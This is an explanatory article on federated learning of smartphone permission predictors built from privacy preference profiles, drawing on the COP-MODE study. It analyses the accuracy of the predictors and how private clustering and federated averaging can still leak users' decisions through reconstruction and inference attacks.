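# Federated learning of privacy preference profiles, and what membership inference attacks still reveal

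## Privacy preference profiles and what a central server learns from them

Smartphone apps need permission to use the camera, read the contact list or look up the phone's location. The owner's choice to allow or deny a request is called a permission decision. People face far too many of these decisions, so researchers have built permission predictors, which are models that take a request, its context and a description of the user, and output allow or deny. The description is usually a privacy profile, a typical pattern of permission decisions that a group of similar users shares.

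A predictor of privacy preferences has to learn from people's real decisions, which are personal. In central training, a server collects everyone's decisions and fits the model to them. In federated learning, each device computes a model update from its own data, and a server combines the updates. The model can still reveal information through a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to determine whether the training data included a given record or a given person's data. The usual remedy is differential privacy, a guarantee that the output distribution of a computation changes by at most a set amount when someone adds or removes one unit of data.

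### Ask once, then grant silently

Android used to show an app's full list of permissions at installation, and the user could accept them all or go without the app. In 2015, Android 6.0 replaced the list with prompts that appear the first time an app requests a resource, much as iOS already did. Once the user taps "allow", the system automatically grants later requests for the same permission, including those the app makes in the background. Users can reverse the decision in the phone's settings, but few do. Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) estimate in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the average Android user faces more than a hundred permission decisions.

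COP-MODE, an EU-funded project of researchers in Portugal and at Cambridge, measured what happens after a user first answers a permission prompt. For *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues lent Android 9 phones to 93 volunteers in Portugal for at least a week each between July 2020 and May 2021, with the volunteers' own apps already installed. A replacement permission manager intercepted the apps' permission checks and turned them into prompts. Participants allowed or denied each request and reported where they were and whether they had expected it. To limit interruptions, the software reused each answer for 30 minutes when the same app requested the same group of permissions again.

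The phones logged 2,180,302 permission checks, about 837 per participant per day, or 35 an hour, nights included. Participants answered 65,261 of them (3%) by hand; reused answers, timeouts and dismissed prompts account for the rest. Mendes and colleagues counted checks, and an app can check whether it holds a permission without requesting it or reading any data. The hourly figure therefore shows how often a strict ask-every-time policy would interrupt someone, but apps may have collected data less often.

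Participants allowed 66% of the requests they answered. They had expected 52% of these requests, had not expected 46%, and were unsure about the rest. They allowed 92% of the requests they expected and 38% of those they did not. Expectation mattered more to some participants than to others. One participant refused most requests, expected or not, while another allowed every expected request and refused every unexpected one, so no single default would suit both.

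Mendes and colleagues also found that 9,950 answers, or 15% of the total, denied a permission that the participant had previously granted to the same app. Stock Android 9 would have allowed all of these requests. Newer versions would do somewhat better. Android 10 lets users limit location access to times when the app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time grants and revokes permissions from apps unused for months. But users who always choose one-time grants have to keep answering prompts.

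In *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning* (2022), Brandão, Mendes and Vilela trained and tested their federated predictor on the COP-MODE data, so their results reflect its skewed sample. Students made up 64.5% of participants, 71% were between 18 and 24, 57% came from computing, and only two people were over 40. They also note that pandemic restrictions kept participants indoors, and more than 80% of the requests reached them at home. Cao, Xia and colleagues recruited far more widely for *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (2021), with 1,719 participants in 10 countries and regions.

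### Borrowing answers from similar people

Asking users about every privacy choice is unworkable, and asking them only once is too coarse, so the remaining option is to predict their preferences. A predictor that learned from one person alone would first need many answers from that person. Profiles avoid this by using other people's answers as well.

In rough outline, someone with a new phone answers a few questions, such as whether games may see their location and whether social apps may read their contacts. The software matches the answers to the closest group and fills in the other settings from what members of that group chose. Smullen and colleagues added an exception. If a group's members disagree too much about a permission, the profile makes no recommendation and the phone asks the user as before.

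Researchers first tried privacy preference profiles on location sharing, in one case with a week of data from 30 people in 2008. Liu, Lin and Sadeh (2013) applied them to app permissions on a much larger scale in *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*. Their data came from LBE Privacy Guard, a security app for rooted phones (those whose owners have unlocked administrator access). Most of its users lived in mainland China. After filtering, they had 28.6 million decisions by 239,402 users, from which they derived six profiles.

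In *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014) also considered why apps request data. They analysed the apps' code to work out whether, for instance, an app requested location for its main function or for an advertising network, and they asked people how comfortable they were with each combination of request and purpose. The 725 respondents, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, supplied 21,657 records, which the researchers grouped into four profiles: unconcerned, conservative, fence-sitter and advanced.

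In *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) collected settings that people had actually chosen, because what people do often differs from what they say in surveys. The 84 participants ran a modified permission manager on their own rooted phones for two weeks. In the second week, they also got a daily message about how often apps had used some permission, so that their final settings would reflect some thought. The study produced 3,559 usable settings, 81% of them "allow". Grouping the participants by their choices gave seven profiles. One permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people, another contained two people who denied most requests, and the other five contained the remaining 15.

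With the profile as an extra input, the predictor's F1 score rose from 74.24% to 90.02%. F1 combines two quantities. Take "allow" as the answer of interest. Precision, P, is then the share of predicted allows that the user really did allow, and recall, R, is the share of the user's real allows that the predictor caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two, but a trivial predictor can still score high when one answer dominates. A predictor that always answered "allow" on those 3,559 settings would have a precision of 81% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of almost 90%. The same predictor would score zero if "deny" were the answer of interest. The score without profiles, 74.24%, is well below that of the constant "allow" predictor, so the reported figures probably treat denial as the answer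 of interest or average over both answers. The gain of nearly 16 points from using profiles is more informative than the 90% score itself.

Eighty-four people is also a small sample. Liu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by drawing samples of different sizes from the 725 survey respondents. F1 improved only slightly beyond 80 to 100 users, so finding a few broad profiles does not require a large sample.

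They then tried the profiles on new people. An assistant on the phone asked at most five questions, assigned a profile and recommended permissions to deny. In a draft of the paper, participants accepted 123 of 167 recommendations, or 73.7%. The published version, *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues), gives 78.7% for a field study of 72 people, 49 of whom used the assistant, according to the university news report *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016). Users later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. Acceptance is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because only 16 people in the draft study received any recommendations, and five of the seven who accepted all of theirs gave trust in the assistant as a reason.

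### Stated preferences and binding permissions

The word "preference" is used loosely in this literature. Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants*, a systematic review of the field, distinguish it from "permission". The operating system enforces permissions, so an app without the location permission does not get the location. A preference only expresses a wish, as with Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track a visitor but granted or withheld no rights. The reviewers found several papers that say "preferences" but deal with permissions. The term "privacy preference profile" usually refers to permissions too.

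The difference affects both the consequences of a mistake and how revealing the training data are. A wrong "allow" from a permission predictor can give an app data immediately, and denying the permission later does not get the data back. The Mechanical Turk respondents gave opinions about apps in a survey, while the COP-MODE participants made binding decisions about their own apps during their daily lives.

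### What one decision looks like on a server

COP-MODE's *Dataset Guide* lists the fields that make up a single decision. The values in this example are invented.

| Field | Example value | What many such records add up to |
|---|---|---|
| User identifier | Participant 17 | A link between all of one person's records |
| Requesting app | Hashed name | The apps the person has |
| App category | Health and fitness | The kind of app, in plain text |
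| Permission | Location | What the app wanted |
| Time | Thursday, 18:42 | Daily and weekly routine |
| Answer | Deny | What the person shares and withholds |
| Source of the answer | The user, by hand | Which decisions were deliberate |
| Place | Other | Time at home, at work and travelling |
| Expected? | No | How the person understands the app |
| Other apps, on screen and in the background | Messaging, banking, a game | A partial inventory of the phone |
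| Network | Mobile data | Time away from familiar Wi-Fi |
| Screen, lock, call and charging state | On, unlocked, no call, unplugged | Sleep and phone calls |
| Calendar event now? | Yes | When the person has appointments |

The project's phones recorded still more than this, including geographic coordinates and the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices nearby.

One record reveals little, but at the COP-MODE average of 25 manual answers a day, a person would produce about 9,000 a year. The lists of running apps would soon include nearly every app on the phone. Hashing the app names without a secret key protects them little, because anyone can hash the public names in the Play Store and look for matches. Times, places and charging states together show roughly when someone gets up, leaves for work and goes to bed. Coordinates are even more sensitive because, as Morel and colleagues point out, visits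 to a clinic or a church allow inferences about health or religion.

Unlike ordinary tracking data, answers to permission requests can show what a person wants to keep private. Suppose someone lets a maps app see their location on most days but refuses every Thursday evening. The refusals keep the location from the app, but they show the server which evenings the person wanted to keep private. If the records include coordinates, the server also has the place. This interpretation is based on the list of fields in the COP-MODE data, and an operator with the raw records could see these patterns without an attack.

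Large-scale central collection has already happened. The LBE app behind the 2013 study uploaded a log at most once a day, when it found Wi-Fi. Each log listed every installed app and its permission settings under a hashed user identifier. Liu, Lin and Sadeh analysed ten days of these logs from 4.8 million phones. Brandão and colleagues object to such designs in general because they expose users' decisions to anyone with access to the server, lawful or not. Users must also trust the operator to delete their data on request and not to use it for anything else.

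### One federated design among 41

Morel and colleagues screened 1,697 distinct search results, followed up citations, and ended with 41 papers on software that uses AI to personalise privacy decisions. Only one system, by Brandão and colleagues, used federated learning. Many of the others require trust in a central server. Few describe a threat model (who might attack the system and with what access), so it is hard to judge whether the designs are safe. The review covers published research, so it does not show how commercial products work.

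A phone could train a predictor without a server, using only its owner's decisions, and would not have to disclose them to anyone. Morel and colleagues cite an earlier permission study in which such offline learning reached almost 95% accuracy. But Brandão and colleagues argue that purely local training requires a lot of input from each user, which brings back the fatigue that prediction was meant to relieve. Their federated predictor learns from many users' decisions while keeping them on the phones, and it performed about as well as a centrally trained one.

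They describe the result as guaranteeing user privacy even against the server. Morel and colleagues object that the paper does not discuss the attacks to which federated learning remains vulnerable, including membership inference. They recommend combining federated learning with differential privacy, which none of the 41 papers had tried, but warn that the added noise can reduce accuracy.

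## Grouping users into profiles without pooling their decisions

The system of Brandão and colleagues needs a set of privacy profiles before it can make predictions. The phones compute these profiles through cryptographic protocols, using either hierarchical clustering, which puts each user in a single profile, or k-means, which can divide a user among several.

### One row of averages per user

For hierarchical clustering, each user is represented by a vector (a row of numbers) with one cell for each combination of app category and permission. Each cell holds the share of those requests that the user allowed, from 0 (denied every time) to 1 (allowed every time). Someone who allowed nine of ten calendar requests from events apps has 0.9 in that cell. Context such as time and place is not used until the prediction stage.

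Most rows have gaps. COP-MODE participants answered an average of about 700 requests each, but location, contacts, phone and storage made up 87% of requests. If answers followed the same split, the other eight permission groups together accounted for only about 90 answers per person across all app categories.

An imputer, a program that estimates missing values from those present, fills the gaps. With access to all users' decisions, it could find that people who deny social apps access to their contacts also tend to deny fitness apps access to their location, and use this to predict the choices of someone who has never installed a fitness app. On a single phone, it can only extrapolate from the owner's own decisions. If the owner has denied most requests so far, the imputer will probably fill the empty cells with denials too, so local filling may exaggerate how strict or lenient people are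 overall.

Brandão and colleagues point out that phones could also use population statistics gathered by secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to a server only the sum of many phones' contributions. In their experiments, though, each user's imputer used only local data.

### From distances to profiles

Hierarchical clustering starts with each user in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left.

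| User | Location for maps apps | Contacts for social apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bruno | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ana and Bruno are 0.22 apart, Bruno and Carla 0.81, and Ana and Carla 1.00, so Ana and Bruno merge first. Their group's distance to Carla depends on the merging rule, and averaging gives 0.90. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the distance of each merge, and cutting it at a chosen distance produces the profiles. A cut at 0.5 would put Ana and Bruno in one profile and Carla in another.

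As a demonstration on pooled data, Brandão and colleagues cut their dendrogram at 4.3 and got three profiles. Users in one denied most requests in most app categories. Users in another allowed nearly everything, with a few exceptions such as the microphone for finance apps and, oddly, the camera for photography apps. The third profile was mixed, with many combinations allowed about as often as denied. Its members may be inconsistent or reacting to context that the averages leave out.

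### Calculating a distance without sharing the rows

The distance between rows X and Y is

d(X, Y) = √(X·X + Y·Y − 2X·Y)

where X·Y, the scalar product, means multiplying the rows cell by cell and adding up the results. Each user can calculate their own X·X or Y·Y, so only the last term needs both rows. For Ana and Bruno, the formula gives √(1.45 + 1.00 − 2 × 1.20) = √0.05, or 0.22.

The system computes the last term privately using a protocol that Vaidya and Clifton designed for two organisations with different columns of the same database, in *Privacy Preserving Association Rule Mining in Vertically Partitioned Data* (2002). Brandão and colleagues take the clustering method built on this protocol from a multi-party paper by Hamidi, Sheikhalishahi and Martinelli. The same three researchers describe a two-party version step by step in *Secure Two-party Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering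 Construction* (2018). Both users first report X·X and Y·Y openly, then proceed as follows.

1. Ana and Bruno agree on a random matrix with one row per cell and half as many columns. With two cells it has a single column, say (1, 2).
2. Ana picks a secret random number, say 3, multiplies the column by it and adds the result to her own row. She sends Bruno (0.9 + 3, 0.8 + 6) = (3.9, 6.8).
3. Bruno takes the scalar product of this with his row, 3.9 × 0.8 + 6.8 × 0.6 = 7.2. He also takes the scalar product of his row with the shared column, 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0, and sends both numbers to Ana.
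4. Ana removes the effect of her random number: 7.2 − 3 × 2.0 = 1.2, the correct value of X·Y.

Ana can now work out Bruno's row as well. If his cells are b₁ and b₂, she knows that b₁ + 2b₂ = 2.0 and 0.9b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 1.2, and only (0.8, 0.6) satisfies both. Hamidi and colleagues require more than two cells, and a single run with longer rows generally gives Ana too few equations to solve for them. But Bruno still sends n/2 unmasked combinations of his n values. A second run with a new random matrix would almost always give her the remaining equations, and two users who had each run the protocol with Bruno could pool their results. The multi-party method has the same weakness if it uses these steps unchanged.

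The original protocol masks Bruno's combinations with further random numbers, but Goethals, Laur and colleagues broke it for vectors of zeros and ones that contain few ones, in *On Private Scalar Product Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2004). After one run, the other party always recovers at least half of such a vector, and almost always all of it. With 1,000 entries and ten masking numbers, the attack works on vectors with up to 49 ones. Where the hidden entries are all zero, only the masks remain, so the attacker can solve for the masks and remove them everywhere else.

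That result does not apply directly to rows of permission averages, which contain fractions and many high values. But the same paper also finds that if someone runs the protocol twice with the same vector but different matrices, subtracting one run from the other cancels the vector and very probably exposes the masks. This works even if the entries are not zeros and ones. In a group of 93 people, each row goes through the protocol 92 times, once with every other user, so colluding users would have the repeated runs they need.

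Better components include a scalar product protocol that Goethals and colleagues built on homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. They proved the protocol secure as long as both parties follow it. *Private Hierarchical Clustering and Efficient Approximation* (2019) covers the whole clustering task for two parties and gives the formal security definition that earlier protocols lacked.

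### Locating a person from distances

Even if a protocol hides the inputs perfectly, its output can still reveal them. Hamidi and colleagues argue that their method reveals only the distances between all records, but those distances may be enough to reconstruct the records.

Suppose Ana and Bruno learn only their own distances to Carla and her openly reported C·C, which is 0.05. Rearranging the distance formula gives them A·C = 0.25 and B·C = 0.20. They know their own rows, so they can write

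0.9c₁ + 0.8c₂ = 0.25

0.8c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 0.20

The only solution is (0.1, 0.2), which is Carla's exact row. Surveyors call this method trilateration. With n cells, it requires n known rows if the target's own scalar product is public and n + 1 if it is not, provided none of the rows is redundant.

With a few hundred cells, the other 92 people in a group of 93 would be too few to pin down someone's whole row this way. An attacker who can register invented users needs no real ones, however. An invented row with a 1 in a single cell and 0 everywhere else reveals the target's value in that cell:

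xᵢ = (X·X + 1 − d²) / 2

For Carla's second cell, d² is 0.65 and the result is (0.05 + 1 − 0.65) / 2 = 0.2. Goethals and colleagues note that this kind of probing works against any scalar product protocol, however good its encryption. The only defence they see is to make participants prove that their inputs are genuine, which often takes a great deal of computation. A clustering protocol could also keep the distances hidden and release only the finished groups.

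### k-means with encrypted centroids

The k-means algorithm sorts points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest centroid (the mean of a cluster), recalculates the centroids and repeats until they stop moving.

In the permission system, each point is one cell of a user's row, made up of an app category, a permission and the average answer. A combination the user has never encountered adds no point, so there are no gaps to fill. If 10 of a user's 100 points are in the first profile, 30 in the second and 60 in the third, the phone describes that user as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). These shares depend partly on which apps the person uses, because every point includes an app category and a permission.

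*Efficient Privacy Preserving Distributed K-Means for Non-IID Data* (Brandão, Mendes and Vilela, 2021) presents the private version. Each phone clusters its own points and encrypts the resulting local centroids homomorphically. It adds random dummy centroids so that the server cannot tell how many are real. The server calculates the encrypted distances between these centroids and its current global centroids, then sends the distances back. The phone decrypts them and assigns each local centroid to the nearest global one. The phones then use secure aggregation to submit the sum and count of the local centroids assigned to each global cluster. The server divides each cluster's total sum by its total count to get the new global centroid, and the cycle repeats.

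They tested the protocol on 114 artificial data sets, each split among 20 simulated clients whose data differed sharply. They compared the clusters from the best of 30 runs with the true ones. The protocol did better than ordinary k-means on pooled data in 56 cases, worse in 43 and equally well in 15. The privacy features typically added a second or two for clients, and more when there were many clusters.

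This design never calculates distances between users, which removes the most direct way to recover their rows. Brandão and colleagues considered whether clients could use trilateration to find the server's global centroids. Their protocol makes this harder because each phone submits only a few local centroids. However, the server still sees each cluster's total and count in every round.

### What a centroid gives away

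The worked example in the 2021 paper leaks one client's centroid. Two clients take part, and after one round the server holds a total of (0.56, 0.57) from two local centroids and a total of (0.28, 0.61) from one. Because the second count is one, the server knows that (0.28, 0.61) is a single client's exact centroid, although secure aggregation hides which client sent it. *Differentially Private Federated k-Means Clustering with Server-Side Data* (Scott, Lampert and Saulpic, 2025) warns of the same problem for any cluster that contains a single data point.

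Slightly larger clusters offer little more protection. Ana and Bruno's centroid is (0.85, 0.7), only 0.11 away from each of them. If Ana sees it and knows that the group has two members, she can double it, subtract her own row and get Bruno's. In a larger group, all the members but one could combine their rows to work out the last member's in the same way. Very small profiles occur in practice. One of the seven that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 had two members.

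It is less obvious what the centroids of larger clusters reveal over several rounds. *On the privacy of federated Clustering* (2023) treated this as the known cryptographic problem of recovering hidden numbers from sums over unknown subsets, and concluded that attackers were unlikely to reconstruct private data. Yang, Luo and Li (2025) overturned that conclusion in *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering*. The earlier analysis relied on attacks designed for random subsets, but k-means clusters change in a regular way, with most points staying in the same cluster from one round to the next and a few switching.

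This regularity can expose individual values even when there are more unknowns than sums. Suppose there are four hidden values, w, x, y and z, and the sums are w + x + y, w + x + z and y + z. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives y − z, and combining this with the third gives both y and z, while w and x stay hidden. Yang and colleagues infer likely switching patterns from how the cluster sums change, then look for values that the resulting equations determine uniquely.

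A run counted as a success if the attack recovered at least one original input exactly. The attack succeeded in 43% to 48% of runs on synthetic sets of 20 points, 45% on a standard set of 150 flower measurements, and 77% on 400 photographs of faces. Releasing only the last six rounds did not reduce these rates. On the synthetic data, about 85% of attacks succeeded when k-means finished in three rounds, but about a quarter or fewer succeeded when it took six or more.

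The server in the permission system receives the same kind of per-round sums, along with counts. A successful attack there would yield a local centroid, which is an average of some of one user's cells with no name attached. Yang and colleagues attacked sets of at most 400 points, so their success rates may not hold for thousands of phones. Still, their results mean that intermediate centroids can't be assumed harmless.

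### Noise on the sums and counts

Diaa, Humphries and Kerschbaum (2024) write in *FastLloyd* that clustering by secure computation alone gives "a false sense of privacy" because it still publishes exact results. They and others add differential privacy to limit the influence of any one record or person on the published results.

For k-means, this means adding random noise to each cluster's sum and count before dividing the sum by the count. The noise has to be large enough to cover the largest change one record could make. A record belongs to only one cluster, so removing it lowers one count by one and changes one sum by at most the record's length, which the software caps in advance. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) applies this method for three rounds and allocates 75% of each round's privacy budget to the sums and 25% to the counts.

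Noise of a given size barely moves the centroid of a large cluster but swamps that of a small one, where exposure is worst. A rough calculation shows what this would mean for the COP-MODE data. The formula that Scott and colleagues use for normally distributed noise is

standard deviation = S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where S is the largest possible change and ε and δ are the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stronger protection. Suppose a row has 240 cells (12 permissions in 20 app categories) and the guarantee covers a user's whole row. S is then √240, or about 15.5. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the noise on each cell of a sum has a standard deviation of about 82. Divided among the 31 members of an average profile, that is an error of about 2.6 in cells whose true values lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take some 820 members per profile, and this covers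 only one release of the sums.

Private k-means needs good starting centroids because each further round uses more of the privacy budget. Scott and colleagues get them from a small set of related data that the server already holds. Phones send noisy totals that show which directions in the data matter most and how many of their points lie near each of the server's points. The server clusters its own points, weighted by those counts, and the phones refine the result with one more set of noisy sums. The best runs then needed few further rounds of k-means, and often none.

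The tests treated each client's entire data as the privacy unit and covered 1,000 to 5,000 synthetic clients and 9,237 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. The method generally beat the other private methods, except at some of the strictest privacy budgets, and its results on the synthetic data improved with more clients. A widely used permission manager could have thousands of users, but the 93 people in COP-MODE are far too few.

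Many clustering methods use a single record as the privacy unit, which in this system would be a single cell. *Fed-BRDECS* (2026) argues that this does little to hide how one client's data divide among clusters. For a user with 100 cells, changing the shares from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) means moving at least 50 cells. A budget of ε = 1 per cell then guarantees at best ε = 50 for the whole change, which is practically no protection.

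If each phone adds its own noise, users need not trust anyone else, but the combined noise is much larger. *Topological Federated Clustering via Gravitational Potential Fields under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that existing methods that protect a client's whole data set stay accurate only at ε above 1, and proposes a new method for stricter budgets. Diaa and colleagues instead have the server add noise to securely aggregated totals that it cannot read, which takes far less noise. They also limit how far a point may lie from its centroid, so that each record has less influence, and report up to 88% less clustering error than earlier private methods. But their guarantee covers only single records, and it assumes that no client will give the server a secret that all the clients share, which is a strong assumption when the clients are thousands of strangers' phones.

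In 2021 Brandão and colleagues decided against differential privacy, partly because they saw no systematic way to choose the amount of noise and partly because it can reduce accuracy and worsen existing biases. The first objection is only partly right, because a formula gives the amount of noise once the designers have set a privacy budget and a cap on each person's contribution. Choosing those settings well is still difficult, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge. Differential privacy does reduce accuracy, especially with few users.

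The hierarchical version releases distances between individual people and computes no totals, so adding noise to sums would not protect it. Noise large enough to hide one person's row would also hide most of the differences between distances that the clustering depends on.

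## Training the permission predictor across phones

Profiles do not answer permission requests by themselves, so Brandão and colleagues train a small neural network as the permission predictor. Every phone runs the same network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The phones send the server these weights instead of their owners' decisions.

### One round of federated averaging

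McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, introduced this way of training and named it federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their examples were keyboards that predict the next word and apps that pick out good photos, where the data are private and people label them by using the phone. Permission decisions fit this description well, since every tap on "allow" or "deny" is a label. The algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds.

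1. The server creates a network with random weights and sends a copy to the phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's decisions. It compares the network's predictions with the real answers for a small batch of requests, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all the decisions several times.
3. Each phone sends its new weights to the server.
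4. The server averages them and sends out the result, and the next round starts from there.

In the original version, the server picks a random fraction of the phones for each round, because the benefit of adding more phones soon diminishes. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging on unmetered Wi-Fi, and only in a few rounds a day. Brandão and colleagues include every phone in every round, which is easy with 93 participants. They stop training when the average no longer changes or after a maximum number of rounds.

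The two papers also describe different averages. McMahan and colleagues weight each phone by how much data it holds:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w_k stands for the weights from phone k, n_k for the number of decisions on that phone, and n for the total across all K phones. Brandão and colleagues describe a plain average, in which every phone counts equally. They cite the Google paper for their method, so their software may have used the weighted version, but they do not mention weighting.

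Suppose Ana has made 900 decisions and Bruno 100. After local training, one model weight is 0.2 on Ana's phone and 1.0 on Bruno's. The average weighted by number of decisions is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, while the plain average is 0.6. With the plain average, each of Bruno's decisions has nine times as much influence on the shared model as each of Ana's.

The weighted version aims for the lowest error per decision, so it favours people whose apps request permissions often. The plain version comes closer to the lowest error per person, which seems fairer for a tool that everybody runs on their own phone, but it lets a few careless taps by a light user move the model further than the weighted version does.

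The weighted formula has a mathematical justification. Training moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Suppose every phone starts from the same weights w and takes a single step using all its data. Phone k then arrives at w − ηg_k, where g_k is its gradient and η is the step size. The weighted average of the results is

w − η·(n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_Kg_K)/n

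The fraction is the gradient over everyone's combined decisions, so after one such step the server has exactly the weights that central training on the pooled data would have produced.

If each phone took only one training step per round, training would require a huge number of rounds, and uploads from phones are slow. Federated averaging lets each phone take many steps before the server averages their models, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the Google experiments. But the result no longer matches central training exactly, and an average of separately trained networks can be useless.

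McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging the networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, the average did much better on the full set of images than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore gives all phones the same starting weights in each round.

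Those 600-image sets were random samples from one collection. Data varies more between phones, since one may hold almost nothing but approvals and another almost nothing but refusals. In the Google tests, which covered images and text, the algorithm also worked when clients' data differed in this way.

### Eleven inputs and a hundred neurons

Brandão and colleagues' network has eleven inputs. Four describe the request: the app's category, the permission, the permission's group, and the function the app called to request it. Six describe the context: the hour, the weekday, the type of network connection, whether the phone is on and unlocked, whether the app is in the foreground, and whether it is the app on display. The last input is the user's profile.

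The predictor does not use where the user was (home, work, travelling or other) or whether the user expected the request. COP-MODE participants had to enter both by hand, and a predictor that asked for them each time would interrupt people as much as the original prompts. Leaving out expectation is a serious limitation because participants' answers depended heavily on it.

Categories have to become numbers before a network can use them. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, so Tuesday becomes a 1 in the Tuesday column and a 0 in the other six. Profiles from hierarchical clustering are also one-hot encoded, but with k-means the network receives the user's share in each profile.

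The columns feed one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and a single output neuron gives the answer. Brandão and colleagues tried layers of 50 to 500 neurons and found little difference. With 120 input columns, for example, the network would have 100 × 120 + 100 weights and biases into the hidden layer and 101 into the output, for a total of 12,201. Each phone would send about 12,000 numbers per round, computed from 700 decisions on average.

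Before training, each phone also balances its data. Users allowed about two thirds of requests overall, and a network can score well on such data by favouring "allow". Each phone therefore repeats records of the rarer answer until its training data contain equal numbers of both. A phone with 90 approvals and 10 refusals would use each refusal about nine times. The phones don't balance the test data, so these keep a realistic mix of answers.

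Balancing the data on each phone hides how often each user refuses requests, which the paper does not discuss. Someone who allows 90% of requests and someone who denies 90% both end up with training data that are half approvals. The network can still learn which requests each profile tends to refuse, but not that some profiles refuse far more often than others. Balancing also fails for a user who has never denied a request, because there are no refusals to repeat.

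### How good is an F1 of 0.90?

Brandão and colleagues used 80% of the data to choose a clustering method and a number of profiles, and kept 20% for a final test, though elsewhere the paper describes a split of 66% and 33%. In the first stage, F1 ranged from 0.87, with private hierarchical clustering and three profiles, to 0.91, with private k-means and nine profiles. Profiles that the phones computed privately worked about as well as profiles from pooled data.

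The final test gave an F1 of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.88 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97. The area summarises how precision and recall trade off as the threshold for answering "allow" changes. Random guessing would give an area of about 0.66, the share of requests in these data that users allowed.

Two other numbers in the paper are probably mistakes. The text gives the best private model an F1 of 0.88, but the results table lists 0.88 as that model's accuracy and 0.91 as its F1. Vilela (2023), one of the three researchers, also gives an F1 of 0.91 in the slides for a talk, *Prediction of User Privacy Preferences in Mobile Devices via Federated Learning*.

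The paper also reports an F1 of "0.744 without profiles", but this figure probably comes from Liu and colleagues. It appears in a passage comparing the two systems and is nearly the same as the 74.24% they reported in 2016 for their own predictor without profiles. We can therefore learn little from it about how much profiles help the federated predictor.

An F1 of 0.90 is also less impressive than it sounds, because 66% of requests were allowed and a predictor that always answers "allow" would score about 0.80. Accuracy shows the improvement more clearly. Always allowing would be wrong about 34% of the time, while the federated predictor was wrong 12% of the time, so it made nearly two thirds fewer errors. Repeating each user's most common answer would be a harder baseline to beat, since some people allow or deny almost everything, but Brandão and colleagues do not report one.

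The paper does not separate wrong approvals from wrong denials, which usually do less harm. Its accuracy of 0.88 and F1 of 0.90 suggest that wrong denials are at least as common as wrong approvals, if both scores cover all test decisions together and about 66% of those decisions were approvals. Training on balanced data would tend to shift errors toward wrong denials.

The predictor did worse for users who denied most requests, partly because F1 depends on the share of requests a user allows. Suppose a predictor gets 90% of approvals and 90% of refusals right for every user. For a user who allows 90 of 100 requests, it correctly predicts 81 approvals and wrongly allows one request, so F1 is 0.94. For a user who allows only 10 of 100, it correctly predicts nine approvals but also wrongly allows nine requests. Precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.64, although the predictor is just as accurate.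 The nine wrong approvals are still a real problem, because the people who care most about refusing requests would get the most unwanted disclosures.

The biggest gap in the evaluation is that it doesn't test new users. Every participant's decisions appear in both the training and test data. People answer similar requests repeatedly, so some test requests must closely resemble ones the network has already seen from the same person. The paper also describes making the profiles before splitting the data, in which case a user's profile already reflects some of the test answers. The scores therefore apply to people who have used the system for a week or more. To measure how well it predicts a new user's decisions, researchers would have to hold out whole users and assign their profiles from a few questions.

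### Central training on the same 93 people

Brandão and colleagues describe their result as comparable to that of centralised methods. They base this on the similar F1 score that Liu and colleagues obtained from a different group of 84 people, and on their own tests comparing pooled with private clustering. They did not train the same network centrally.

Mendes, Cunha and colleagues (2022) provide a closer comparison in *Enhancing User Privacy in Mobile Devices Through Prediction of Privacy Preferences*, where they trained predictors centrally on the same COP-MODE data. Their best model without profiles combined 100 one-question decision trees and reached an F1 of 0.808. Always giving the most common answer scored 0.80, so they called F1 misleading and turned to ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen approved request a higher score than a randomly chosen refused one.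 On that measure, the model scored 0.827 and the constant answer scored 0.5, no better than chance.

Profiles raised F1 to 0.88 and ROC AUC to about 0.90. Adding whether the user expected each request as an input raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.957. Mendes and colleagues tried to predict this expectation so that users would not have to enter it, but the predictions were too inaccurate to help.

The federated F1 of 0.90 is slightly above the central 0.88, but the studies used different models, inputs and test procedures, so the difference does not show that federated training works better. Their clustering results also differed, with k-means doing worse than hierarchical clustering in every central test but better in most of the federated ones. Keeping the decisions on the phones does not appear to have reduced accuracy much for these 93 people.

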